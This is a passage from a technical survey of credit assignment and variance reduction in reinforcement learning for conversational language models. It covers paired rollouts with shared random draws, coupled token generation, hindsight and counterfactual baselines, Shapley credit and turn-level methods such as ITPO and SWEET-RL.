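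Choosing a key means assuming which events count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient whose appointment is with a different health worker in each scenario. The draw stays the same if it is keyed to the appointment, but changes if it is keyed to the patient and the worker. Similarly, if the model asks about budget first in one conversation and last in the other, a developer has to decide whether to match the users' first messages or their answers about budget. If the key included the model's exact words, any difference in wording would produce a new draw, and the conversations would rarely share draws as intended. If the key left out the turn, the user would get the same draw every time, so a momentary lapse of attention would last the whole conversation.

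### Sharing a persona, events or tokens

The simplest way to give two conversations the same user is to give the simulator the same goal and persona, a description of the user's character, in both. The goal alone isn't enough, because users who want the same thing can communicate differently. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) generates groups of such users. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) gives simulated users numerical traits, including patience, and turns some combinations of traits into instructions for the simulator. Rates of achieving the goal differed by 15.8 percentage points between its best and worst personas.

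Sharing the persona might not remove much noise. Even if half the conversations used the best persona and half the worst, a gap of 15.8 points would explain only about 2.5% of the variance in a pass-or-fail result with a success rate near 50%. In the example, patience explains almost half of the variance. Personas may matter more within a single task than on average across many, but most of the luck may still come from what the user says at each turn, which the persona doesn't fix.

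*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) compares models on the same tasks with the same personas and fixed traits. Across three repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores was at most 2.0 points. The averages are therefore stable, but individual conversations could still vary a great deal, because an average over 1,000 tasks would have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points even if every result were an independent draw.

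Event-keyed draws could keep more of the randomness the same in both conversations. A developer could split the simulator into a program that decides whether the user supplies a detail, misunderstands or leaves, and a language model that puts the decision into words. The program could use the same keyed draws in both conversations, but the probability of each decision would depend on what the model had written to the user. This method would need realistic probabilities for each decision, and Sakib's results support it only for tool faults.

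Token-level coupling uses the same random numbers to sample the tokens in each compared conversation. It uses the Gumbel-max method, which adds an independent random number from the standard Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. This method chooses each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Two texts that use the same random numbers will usually get the same next token if the model's probabilities are similar in both.

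*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Its method, TWICE, returns to one turn of a finished attempt, draws an alternative action, and continues with the original attempt's random numbers. The search tool always gives the same results for the same query, so the only randomness after the branch comes from the model's choices. Sakib's design instead shares the environment's randomness and leaves the model's choices independent.

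Surio and colleagues compared several ways of naming the random numbers, using a 3-billion-parameter model. To check the credit assigned to each action, they estimated its true advantage from 128 additional rollouts. The table counts wrong signs only among actions whose advantage was at least 0.05 in absolute value.

| Random numbers shared after the branch | Correlation of results | Credit with the wrong sign | Accuracy after training |
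|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 20.4% | 41.2% |
| One sequence for the whole attempt | 0.29 | 14.8% | 41.6% |
| Matched by turn and position | 0.49 | 8.6% | 42.3% |
| Matched by turn, line and position | 0.57 | 6.9% | 42.7% |

A single sequence of random draws loses its alignment as soon as one turn is longer than the other, while matching draws by turn and line restores it at the next line. Much of the drop in wrong signs comes from ties, which made up 71% of training pairs, compared with 48% for a similar method with independent draws. The remaining verdicts also improved, with about 24% having the wrong sign, compared with 42% for the other method.

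Surio and colleagues also prove that coupling makes small effects easier to detect. For an effect of size Δ on pass-or-fail results, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ² if the worse action rarely wins. If asking were better by only 0.05 in the example, an evaluator who shared all the draws would need about twice as many pairs, while one who used separate users would need four times as many.

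The method also improved Tree-GRPO from 40.5% to 41.8% without generating more text. But it works less well for actions with larger effects. The correlation was 0.72 for actions that made almost no difference and 0.21 for those with the largest effects, because very different texts lead to different next tokens. The correlation also fell to 0.50 when the agent could make eight searches instead of four, and to 0.36 when the search tool randomly replaced 30% of the passages.

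All this suggests that token-level coupling would help less in dialogue. A clarifying question and an immediate answer lead to very different user messages, so the same random numbers may produce users who have little in common. Surio and colleagues didn't test simulated users.

### Comparing models with shared token noise

Evaluators can use the same technique to compare two models on one prompt. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave pairs of models the same random numbers for answering test questions. They needed 40% fewer samples than with independent draws to estimate the difference between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions with the same accuracy. The reduction was as much as 75% for more similar models, but there was essentially none for very different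 models. The method requires both models to use the same set of tokens.

Coupling doesn't change the average difference in scores, but it can change how often each model wins. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one model gives the preferred answer with probability p while another gives it with a higher probability p′. With independent draws, the weaker model wins p(1 − p′) of the time. With coupled draws, it never wins, and the stronger model wins p′ − p of the time.

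This can even change a ranking of three models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| Model | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Second | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The first model ranks last with independent draws and first with coupled draws because the scoring rule gives no credit for ties. If each tie counted as half a win, both designs would rank the first model highest, the third next and the second last, which is also their order by average success. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that randomness may confound rankings based on independent draws, but it does not cause the reversal in this example.

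They found a similar effect in practice when GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions from real users. With independent draws, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupled draws, the original model alone ranked first, with 36.7% to the compressed version's 35.6%, and there were 24% more ties between the two. These were single answers, so no user replies affected the results. In a conversation, the user's messages would soon differ, which would make the models' probabilities differ too.

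### Sharing seeds between training runs

Developers can also pair whole training runs, for example to compare two training methods. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) studied this using an economic simulation in which a government and 100 households learn how to behave. Sharma trained them with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. For total output and wealth inequality, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. If results vary equally in both versions, a correlation of 0.9 means that paired runs estimate the difference as precisely as ten times as many independent runs.

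In one comparison, a basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to +0.018 when Sharma treated the same 44 runs as independent. Sharma suspects that the seed largely determined which of a few broad tax policies the government learned, and that adding a basic income changed the details.

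Training language models may not produce such strong correlations. Sakib used matching seeds for the paired and independent runs, so both saw the same tasks in the same order. Under tool faults, the correlation between their average success rates during training was about −0.4. Three pairs of runs are far too few to estimate a correlation, but there was no sign that matching the seeds helped. Sharma warns that a negative correlation makes paired seeds less efficient than independent ones, which is a reason to check the correlation in a pilot before relying on the design.

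## Hindsight baselines and counterfactual credit

Pairing conversations requires control over the user's random draws. With only one finished conversation, a trainer can still remove some of the luck by comparing the reward with a better estimate of the expected reward. For example, success with a patient user is weaker evidence of the model's skill than success with an impatient one. It is hard to decide which facts that emerged during the conversation the estimate may use.

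### Why subtracting V adds no bias

Policy-gradient methods, which include group-relative training, make a reply more likely in proportion to how well the conversation went afterwards. Let Sₜ be the score of the model's reply at turn t, meaning the gradient of its log-probability, as in the analysis of paired rollouts. The update from one conversation is

g = Σₜ Sₜ (R − b(sₜ)),

where b is the baseline. The argument that pairing adds no bias relied on the score averaging to zero. This holds at any history because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1:

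E[Sₜ | sₜ] = Σ_a π(a | sₜ) ∇ log π(a | sₜ) = Σ_a ∇π(a | sₜ) = ∇1 = 0.

Any function of the history can therefore serve as the baseline without changing the average update. The usual choice is V because it removes much of the noise.

In the example with patient and impatient users, suppose one parameter controls whether the model asks a question or answers at once, and the model is currently equally likely to do either. The score is then +0.5 for asking and −0.5 for answering, and the average update is 0.025 whatever the baseline. The variance of an update from one conversation is 0.137 with no baseline and 0.061 with V = 0.55. The remaining variance comes from R − V, which depends almost entirely on luck.

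### Using information from later in the conversation

Mesnard and colleagues show that a baseline can use some information from after an action, which researchers have usually excluded. They imagine Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, Alice's ordinary baseline is 0, because she had no reason to expect a win. She therefore learns to repeat her mistakes. If she instead subtracts the expected result of playing alongside someone as good as Megan, which is close to 1, she learns almost nothing from the win. The baseline can account for Megan's skill because Alice's actions in the game did not affect it.

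Let Φ be any information taken from the complete conversation, and let V(s, Φ) = E[R | s, Φ]. The theorem says that if Φ is independent of the model's reply given the history, V(s, Φ) can replace V(s) without changing the average update. The mean squared advantage estimate also can't increase:

E[(R − V(s, Φ))²] ≤ E[(R − V(s))²].

The first part follows from the same argument as before. Finding out Φ doesn't change the probability of any reply, so the score still averages to zero.

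In the example, patience meets this condition. The baseline becomes 0.90 for patient users and 0.20 for impatient ones, which cuts the mean squared advantage estimate from 0.2475 to 0.125. The variance of the update halves, from 0.061 to 0.031. Pairing conversations whose users are equally patient also halved the variance, but this method needs only one conversation, provided the trainer has good estimates of the two averages.

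The text of the user's reply does not meet the condition, because it carries information about the model's opening. "My budget is 500 dollars" probably follows a question, while "No, that isn't what I meant" probably follows an immediate answer. A baseline fitted to such messages can therefore depend on both the user's patience and the model's opening, and it predicts 0.95, 0.25, 0.85 or 0.15. The mean square of R minus the baseline falls a little further, to 0.1225, but R minus the baseline now averages zero after both openings, so the model learns nothing. This is the same mistake as adjusting for a mediator. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, since every outcome seems due to chance.

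### Correcting for a dependent Φ

If Φ does depend on the reply, a correction can remove the bias. The trainer subtracts

[π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ)] · V(s, Φ),

where P(a | s, Φ) is the probability, in hindsight, that the model had given reply a. In the example about missing details, suppose the model asks half the time and Φ records whether the user gave the details. Without the correction, the baseline is 0.7 or 0.2 and asking appears to have no benefit. But when a user gives details, there is a 73% chance that the model had asked. The corrected baseline is therefore 0.48 if it did ask and 1.28 if it didn't. For users who gave no details, the figures are 0.45 and 0.13. The baseline now averages 0.475 after either opening, and the estimated advantages have the correct averages of +0.125 and −0.125.

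However, the mean squared estimate is 0.266, worse than the 0.249 from an ordinary baseline. The correction also fails if Φ rules out a reply the model could have given, as the full text of a user's message often would.

### Learning what to keep

Mesnard and colleagues therefore try to make Φ independent of the action. Their method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment, trains several networks together. One compresses the whole episode into Φ. A second predicts the reward from the history and Φ, and a third predicts the agent's action from the same information. The first network is trained to make the reward easy to predict without making the third network's predictions any better than the policy's own probabilities. The penalty for revealing more about the action is the KL divergence between those probabilities and the third network's predictions.

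The weak point is the guessing network, because if it misses a clue about the action, Φ will appear safe when it isn't. In Mesnard and colleagues' small games, the network chooses among a few actions, but in dialogue it would need to assign probabilities to entire replies. A developer could instead test whether a classifier given Φ can tell the actual reply from another one sampled at the same history. This would detect some leaks but couldn't prove that there were none.

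The same paper also describes inferring the hidden cause with a probabilistic model, which may use both the action and the outcome. Suppose nobody recorded patience in the example. After a question and a success, the user was patient with probability 0.79, so the baseline is the average of 0.90 and 0.20 weighted by 0.79 and 0.21, which is 0.75. Doing the same for the other three combinations of opening and outcome gives a baseline that averages exactly 0.55 after either opening, so it adds no bias.

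This works only if the inference is exact. A judge who inferred patience from success or failure alone, ignoring the opening, would shrink the measured difference between the openings from 0.10 to 0.05. Exact inference also requires the success rate of each opening with each type of user, and a trainer who had those figures would already know which opening is better. With a user simulator, looking up the persona is much easier.

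### Experiments with chance rewards

The main test of Counterfactual Credit Assignment is a grid game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects ten apples in the second, and can open a door in the third if it has the key. Opening the door earns 1 point. Each apple is worth either 1 or 10 points, and chance decides which for the whole episode. An agent that collects every apple gets 10 or 100 points from them, so its ordinary baseline is 55:

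| | Valuable apples | Cheap apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, took key and opened door | +46 | −44 |
| Ordinary baseline, did neither | +45 | −45 |
| Baseline that includes the apples' value, took key and opened door | +1 | +1 |
| Baseline that includes the apples' value, did neither | 0 | 0 |

An actor-critic method with an ordinary baseline needed around 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while Counterfactual Credit Assignment learned to do so quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the game.

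In another game, each episode combined up to six tasks, with rewards between 2 and 100 points. The new method learned all of them within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the ordinary method had learned only the tasks with large rewards.

Imperfect independence did hurt performance in a simpler test, where the agent received a noisy reward and a list of numbers that mixed its action with the noise. With very little noise, the method did worse than ordinary training because it attributed part of the action's effect to chance. Weakening the independence penalty made this much worse. In a version where other learning agents supplied the randomness, as users do in dialogue, the method beat ordinary training but never found the best policy.

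None of these tests involved language.

### Known inputs and hindsight credit

A trainer who knows that a fact is independent of the model's reply can include it in the baseline. Mao and colleagues did this in 2018 for environments driven partly by outside inputs that the agent can't affect. Mesnard and colleagues mention a similar technique in training for StarCraft II, where the baseline could include what the opponent could see at that moment. In dialogue, the baseline could include the simulated user's persona and private goal, as long as the developer fixes them before the conversation and the model never sees them.

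Hindsight credit assignment, introduced by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2019, uses later information differently. It compares the probability of an action given the eventual outcome with its probability beforehand. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s).

In the example, 54.5% of successful conversations begin with a question, compared with 50% of all conversations, so the ratio is 0.545 / 0.5 = 1.09, which equals 0.60 / 0.55. This ratio is the same for every successful conversation that began with a question, whether or not the user was patient. It measures how much asking helps on average and doesn't correct for the luck in a particular conversation. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) makes the same point about recent versions for language models, noting that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from causal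 contribution.

Hindsight credit has been tested several times on language models, unlike Counterfactual Credit Assignment. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adding this signal to GRPO raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% in a simulated web shop and from 77.6% to 91.4% in simulated household tasks.

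These are large gains, but the quantity behind them isn't really the hindsight ratio. Instead of dividing by the action's probability without the outcome, Tan and colleagues divide by the average score of all the actions in the same attempt. Suppose a stock phrase scores 0.9 whether or not the prompt reveals the outcome, while a useful question rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The average with the outcome revealed is 0.7, so the stock phrase gets a ratio of 1.29 and the question only 0.71, although only the question became more likely. (The method ignores negative signals in successful attempts, which limits the damage.)

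*RELACE* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the same action with and without the final outcome in the prompt, for both failed and successful attempts. *HISR* (2026) also makes a like-for-like comparison, using the ratio between a separate hindsight model and the policy. The tree method of Mukherjee and colleagues belongs to the same family. These methods all target agents that act in an environment and receive observations, so the results don't show how well hindsight credit works with unpredictable people.

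### What this user would have said

The baselines so far average over a group of users, such as all patient ones. A more ambitious approach estimates the counterfactual reply, which is what this same user would have said in the same situation had the model replied differently. This differs from Q, which estimates what would happen with future users if the model asked a question, because the counterfactual concerns one user who has already responded to something else.

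Structural causal models make the second question precise. They treat each event as the result of a fixed function of its causes and some random noise. For a user's message, this means

u = f(s, a, U),

where U stands for everything else that influenced the message, such as the user's mood and knowledge. Finding the counterfactual takes three steps. First infer U from what the user actually said, then replace a with the other reply, and then apply f again with the same U.

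The trouble is that many different functions give the same probabilities. In the example about missing details, 80% of users supply them after a question and 30% after an immediate answer. Suppose U is a random number between 0 and 1, and a user gives details after an immediate answer if U is below 0.3. After a question, the same user might give details if U is below 0.8, if a new and unrelated number is below 0.8, or if U is above 0.2. Each rule yields 80%, but they disagree about individuals:

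| Rule after a question | Users silent after an immediate answer who would have given details if asked | Users who gave details after an immediate answer and would also have done so if asked | Variance of the question's effect on giving details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, below 0.8 | 71% | 100% | 0.25 |
| New number, below 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 0.37 |
| Same number, above 0.2 | 100% | 33% | 0.65 |

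No amount of data would let us choose between these rules. Even a perfect randomized trial shows only one reply per user, and all three rules fit the results equally well.

Training doesn't require the right one. The average effect of asking is 0.50 in every row, and Mesnard and colleagues argue that an inaccurate counterfactual therefore still leads to the best policy, though perhaps more slowly. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives the general identity that if the alternative reply comes from the policy itself, the average difference between the actual and the alternative outcome is the advantage, even if both share random draws. A trainer can pick the rule with the lowest variance. But any answer about whether a particular reply lost a particular customer depends on an untestable assumption.

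As a compromise, the trainer can keep only information Φ that is independent of the reply. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under a further technical assumption, the data then determine the counterfactual. For a user known only to be patient, the chance of success would have been 0.95 if the model had asked.

### Replaying the noise in a text

With two options, the Gumbel-max method gives the first rule in the table. Token-level coupling is also based on this method. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use it in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* to ask how a text would have continued if an earlier word had been different. They store the state of the random-number generator at each token, change the word, and generate the rest with the original noise.

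This choice is appealing because it has counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome switches from the original token to another only if the other token has become relatively more likely. A user who volunteered details after an immediate answer would therefore certainly have given them when asked, which seems sensible. However, Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the suitability of stability depends on the application, and that other researchers dispute whether it is always appropriate.

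They tested the method on two models with about 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and two single-token changes to each response. Text generated with the same noise was closer to the original than text generated with new noise. Even so, small changes could have large effects. In one story, renaming the captain from Lyra to Maeve left the next sentence intact but turned a sad ending into a happy one.

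For a simulated user, this counterfactual describes what a known program would have produced, but a real person has no stored noise to replay. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model as a stand-in for the writer. For each token of a student's essay, the method draws noise under which the model would have chosen that token. It then changes the requested grade and generates the essay again with that noise, to show the student an improved version of their own work.

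On school summaries, the full system scored 0.39 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.67 for agreement with the requested grades. A method that replaced selected words scored 0.50 on similarity but only 0.10 on agreement. This is useful for teaching, but neither measure tests whether the student would have written that text. Applied to a user's message, the method would produce a plausible alternative that resembles the real one, but a trainer couldn't check it against what the user would have written.

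### Counterfactual Shapley credit

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the second rule in the table, independent noise. Its method replays an episode with some of the agent's actions replaced. It reuses the original result while the state and action match the original, and draws a new one as soon as either differs. Li, Lee and Bareinboim point out that this assumption restricts only how the environment is described, since a model of this kind can fit any set of transition probabilities.

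To divide the credit among T actions, they use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Let R^Z be the expected reward after replacing the actions in a set Z with draws from a baseline policy, normally the agent's own. Action t receives

φₜ = Σ_Z w(Z) [R^Z − R^(Z ∪ {t})], with w(Z) = |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!,

where the sum covers every set Z of other actions. In words, one replaces the actions one at a time in a random order, and φₜ is the average drop in reward when it is action t's turn. The credits add up to the actual reward minus the expected reward with every action replaced.

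Li and colleagues want such credit to meet four criteria:

- An action that didn't affect the outcome gets zero.
- An action that did affect it gets something other than zero.
- Credit is larger when the baseline policy was more likely to choose alternatives that would have changed the outcome.
- Credit is larger when the action's effect is larger.

They say their formula satisfies all four. The proof for the second is incomplete because an action could help in some combinations and hurt equally in others, and its credit would then cancel to zero.

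The first criterion also depends on the noise model. Suppose a coin toss after the reply decides whether the user succeeds, so the reply has no influence. If the user succeeds, and the method then substitutes a different reply and tosses a new coin, the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.5 and the irrelevant reply gets credit. If the user fails, the reply gets equal blame, so the errors average out across conversations, but the credit in any single conversation still contains luck.

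### The SkillLuck task

Li and colleagues test the method on a task called SkillLuck, in which the first of 100 actions leads to one of two branches. The agent gets either 1 point or nothing, depending on its last action on the skill branch and on a coin toss on the luck branch. If an agent acts at random and wins on the skill branch, replacing only the first action lowers the expected reward to 0.75, and replacing the last action, with or without the first, lowers it to 0.50. Without the task's slight discounting, the first action gets a credit of 0.125, the last gets 0.375, and the 98 in between get nothing.

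Without added noise, several existing methods learned the task as well as or better than Li and colleagues' method. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, which adds up to about 29 points of noise over an episode. The best play on the skill branch is worth only about 0.45 points more than the luck branch. With this noise, their method beat all the others, including Counterfactual Credit Assignment, and two standard policy-gradient methods failed. Each condition had 50 runs.

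In a related task where only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% and 5% for the same two standard methods. The replay doubles the number of steps per episode, but the method needed about a quarter as many episodes as the weaker of the two, so it took about half as many steps in total.

All the training experiments used tiny environments, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model.

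### Conversations that never rejoin

The noise cancels in SkillLuck because the agent's position doesn't depend on most of its actions. After the replay replaces a middle action, the agent returns to the original state at the next step, and the remaining noise is identical. In dialogue, the state is the entire history, so one changed word makes every later state different. Under the resampling rule, the replay would keep everything before the first replaced reply and resample everything after it, so it would be an ordinary branch with no shared noise after the split.

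The Shapley formula can't restore what the resampling loses. Take a conversation with two model turns, use the model itself as the baseline policy, and assume that a replacement never reproduces the original text. The credits are then

φ₁ = ½ [R − V(s₁)] + ½ [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] and φ₂ = ½ [R − V(s₂)].

The second turn gets half the credit an ordinary baseline would give it, and that credit is still affected by the same luck. The first turn's credit includes V(s₂) − V(s₁), which is affected by luck in the user's first message.

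The amount of luck a counterfactual removes therefore depends on what the trainer holds fixed. Suppose the model in the running example answered a patient user at once and succeeded, and the trainer wants to know what would have happened if it had asked a question instead. With a newly drawn user, asking would succeed 60% of the time, so the actual success looks better by 0.40. With another patient user, asking would succeed 95% of the time, and the difference falls to 0.05. If the later random draws also stay the same, asking is certain to succeed, and the difference is 0. The resampling method can hold the user's patience fixed if the trainer includes the persona in the state. It can also hold the later draws fixed if the trainer reuses them for events that count as the same in both conversations.

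For real users, a model could try to edit the reply the user actually gave. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how an observed outcome would change under another action, then use the predicted rewards as baselines. Like Mesnard and colleagues, they find that any structural model consistent with the environment keeps the average update unbiased. They also prove that editing can be easier to learn than predicting from scratch when the environment's randomness is complex enough or outweighs the effect of actions. Under those conditions, N pairs of outcomes with shared noise are more useful in the worst case than 2N separate outcomes.

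People can't supply such pairs. Kim and colleagues instead recover the noise by inverting an ordinary prediction model, but their method uses numerical states and a short list of actions, so it would need adapting to text. It also works best when actions change little, so it probably can't compare a clarifying question with an immediate answer, because the two lead to completely different messages. It is more likely to work for two wordings of the same question, because the user's answer to one contains most of what they would have said to the other.

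## Turn-level credit when a conversation cannot be replayed

With real customers, a trainer can't branch the conversation, use the same random draws across conversations or look up the customer's persona. The trainer can still divide a conversation's result among its turns, so that a useful question gets more credit than a stock apology. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) prepares for this by splitting real users' conversations with coding agents into segments and linking evidence of success, such as code commits, to particular segments.

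Dividing credit among turns doesn't necessarily remove luck. Suppose nothing the model says in a ten-turn conversation affects the result, and every user message is equally unpredictable. Ideally, the model would learn nothing from it. If every turn gets the whole reward minus the starting value, its credit contains the luck of all ten user messages. If each turn gets only the change in value up to the model's next turn, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), its credit still contains the luck of one message, so the variance of the update falls to a tenth rather than to zero. Crediting each turn with its advantage, which is zero here, would produce no update.

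### Decision density

How much turn-level credit helps depends on how many turns matter. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a turn routine if every reply the model might give leads to the same distribution of final rewards. For example, an agent that has decided to look at failing software tests gets much the same result whether it reruns them or reads a saved log. The decision density ρ is the expected number of turns that aren't routine, divided by the total number of turns.

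In whole-conversation training, routine turns, where the choice of reply doesn't affect the reward, add nothing to the average update because their scores average to zero. But in each conversation, the trainer multiplies those scores by the overall result, which adds noise. Turn-level training with exact advantages avoids this noise because the advantages are zero at routine turns. If the number of turns that matter stays fixed while routine turns accumulate, the variance of the whole-conversation update grows in proportion to the conversation's length, while the signal stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio of turn-level training, relative to whole-conversation training, therefore scales as ρ^(−1/2), where ρ is the fraction of turns that matter. Cutting ρ to a quarter doubles this relative ratio.

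This result assumes that the model keeps varying its replies at routine turns, that conversations in a group don't all get the same reward, and that the turn-level method knows the exact advantages. If its estimates contain errors that average to zero, the ratio grows only as

1 / √(ρ + σ²),

where σ² measures the noise these errors add to the update. With ρ = 0.02, for instance, σ² = 0.1 would lower the ratio from 7.1 to 2.9, ignoring constant factors.

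Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in a small artificial game in which an agent picks doors and only some choices matter. As ρ fell from 1 to 1/51, the turn-level method's signal-to-noise advantage rose from 2.3 to 17.4, with a fitted exponent of −0.508. The benefit for learning was much smaller. Both methods needed about the same number of training steps at ρ = 1, and the whole-conversation method needed about twice as many at ρ = 1/51.

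The game had no random transitions, so the change in value after each action equaled the advantage. In dialogue, the user's next message also changes V, so even a perfect estimate of V would leave noise at routine turns. This noise acts much like the errors in the formula, so it could cancel much of the gain from low density. Nobody has measured ρ for language-model agents in this way. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a failed attempt with nine correct turns before the decisive mistake, which suggests a low density, but a few such cases can't establish a typical value.

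### Learning turn scores from final results

Implicit turn-wise policy optimization (ITPO), the method of Wang and colleagues, estimates each turn's contribution without anyone labelling turns. It trains a second language model, π_φ, alongside the one that talks to users. The score of the model's k-th reply is

rₖ = β Σ log[π_φ(token) / π_ref(token)],

where the sum covers the reply's tokens, π_ref is a frozen reference model and β sets the scale. Training adjusts π_φ until σ(r₁ + r₂ + …) predicts the final reward as well as possible. Replies that tend to occur in successful conversations end up with high scores. Scores for single tokens fluctuated a lot during training, while the ranking of whole turns settled quickly.

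A reply's score depends only on the history and the reply, so it is the same whether the user then cooperates or leaves. Luck in how users respond affects the score only through the fitting of π_φ. It partly averages out over many conversations, though σ introduces a distortion like the one in trajectory-level DPO. Some of the luck in a conversation can still affect that conversation's own scores, because ITPO updates π_φ on each batch of conversations before scoring them.

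The normalized version, Norm-ITPO, brings the luck back. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and multiplies them by the actual result:

credit for turn k = R · exp(rₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/η),

where η controls how evenly the turns share the credit. If the shares in a three-turn conversation are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a success gives the turns those amounts and a failure gives them all zero. A good question to an impatient user who leaves therefore earns nothing, and an immediate answer to a patient user can earn 0.6.

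Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks with a simulated user. The table gives the results with GRPO. BLEU measures how closely a text's wording matches a target.

| How the turns get credit | Math tutoring, accuracy | Document writing, BLEU | Medical advice, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All get the final result | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
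| Shares chosen by a language model | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Norm-ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Norm-ITPO, which reintroduces luck, beat ITPO on the main measure in eight of nine comparisons across three tasks and three training algorithms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the raw scores, which drifts during training. Luck may have been a smaller problem than this drift in these conversations, which lasted at most five or six turns.

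Three experts also picked the best and worst model turns in 32 conversations, 64 decisions in total. ITPO's scores matched 47 of them and Norm-ITPO's matched 48, compared with 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and an expected 16 for random guessing. This is good evidence that the scores track what people consider a good reply, but weaker evidence that they track a reply's effect on the result. That is because the experts judged quality after the fact and may have had the outcome bias that people show in other settings.

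### A critic that knows the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring model, or critic, information that the conversational model never sees. The paper's benchmark, ColBench, has a programming task and a web design task. In the programming task, the model has up to ten rounds to find out what a simulated colleague wants and write a Python function, which must pass ten hidden tests. The colleague can see a reference solution, and so can the critic during training.

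The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task. If A(s, a, c) is its score for a reply, given the history and the reference solution c, it minimizes

−log σ(β Σₜ A(winner's turn t) − β Σₜ A(loser's turn t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with sums of advantages in place of rewards. The score is a log-probability ratio like ITPO's, averaged over the reply's tokens instead of summed. Without that averaging, the trained model's replies got shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

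Once the critic is trained, the conversational model writes 16 alternative replies at each turn of the recorded conversations. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the model to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half. This stage compares replies to the same history and needs no further messages from the user, so it suits conversations that cannot be replayed.

Zhou and colleagues justify the formula by proving that the advantages add up to the reward, but their proof assumes that the same reply always leads to the same user message. When user replies are random, the sum leaves out the luck terms, just as trajectory-level DPO does. The reference solution removes part of the problem because both conversations in a pair concern the same hidden goal, so differences in what users want can't explain which one won. The result may still depend on how clearly the user answered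 a question.

The remaining luck may do less harm here than in DPO on whole conversations. In the example with patient and impatient users, fitting verdicts to outcomes roughly halved the lead of asking over answering. The second stage of SWEET-RL uses only the critic's ranking, so asking would still rank first with half the lead. Using only the ranking wouldn't help if luck reversed the order, which is a greater risk in the web design task, where results have many grades.

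With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, SWEET-RL passed all the tests in 40.4% of programming tasks, the same as GPT-4o, while DPO on whole conversations reached 34.4%. In web design, its pages were closer to the target than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, compared with 42.8% for DPO. Without the hidden reference solution, SWEET-RL solved only 31.2% of the programming tasks, fewer than DPO, so scoring individual turns was not enough by itself to beat whole-conversation training. SWEET-RL also did worse than DPO when it had only 3,000 training conversations.

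The critic has a reference solution here because the researchers built each task around one. But someone who wants help writing a difficult letter usually has no finished version to give the critic.

### The user's next message as evidence

Zhao and colleagues look for evidence about individual turns in the user's reactions. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), treats everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment. The simulated user writes each message together with a private label for what it is doing, and FACA converts the label into a number:

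- +1 if the user confirms a proposal, gives a requested fact or ends the conversation satisfied
- 0 if the user is vague or the label is unusable
- −1 if the user asks for an explanation, challenges a solution or changes their mind

FACA normalizes this number as GRPO does, using the reactions at the same turn in all conversations from the same prompt. It then adds half of the result to the usual GRPO credit for the final outcome. The agent never sees the labels, and the method needs no critic or extra conversations.

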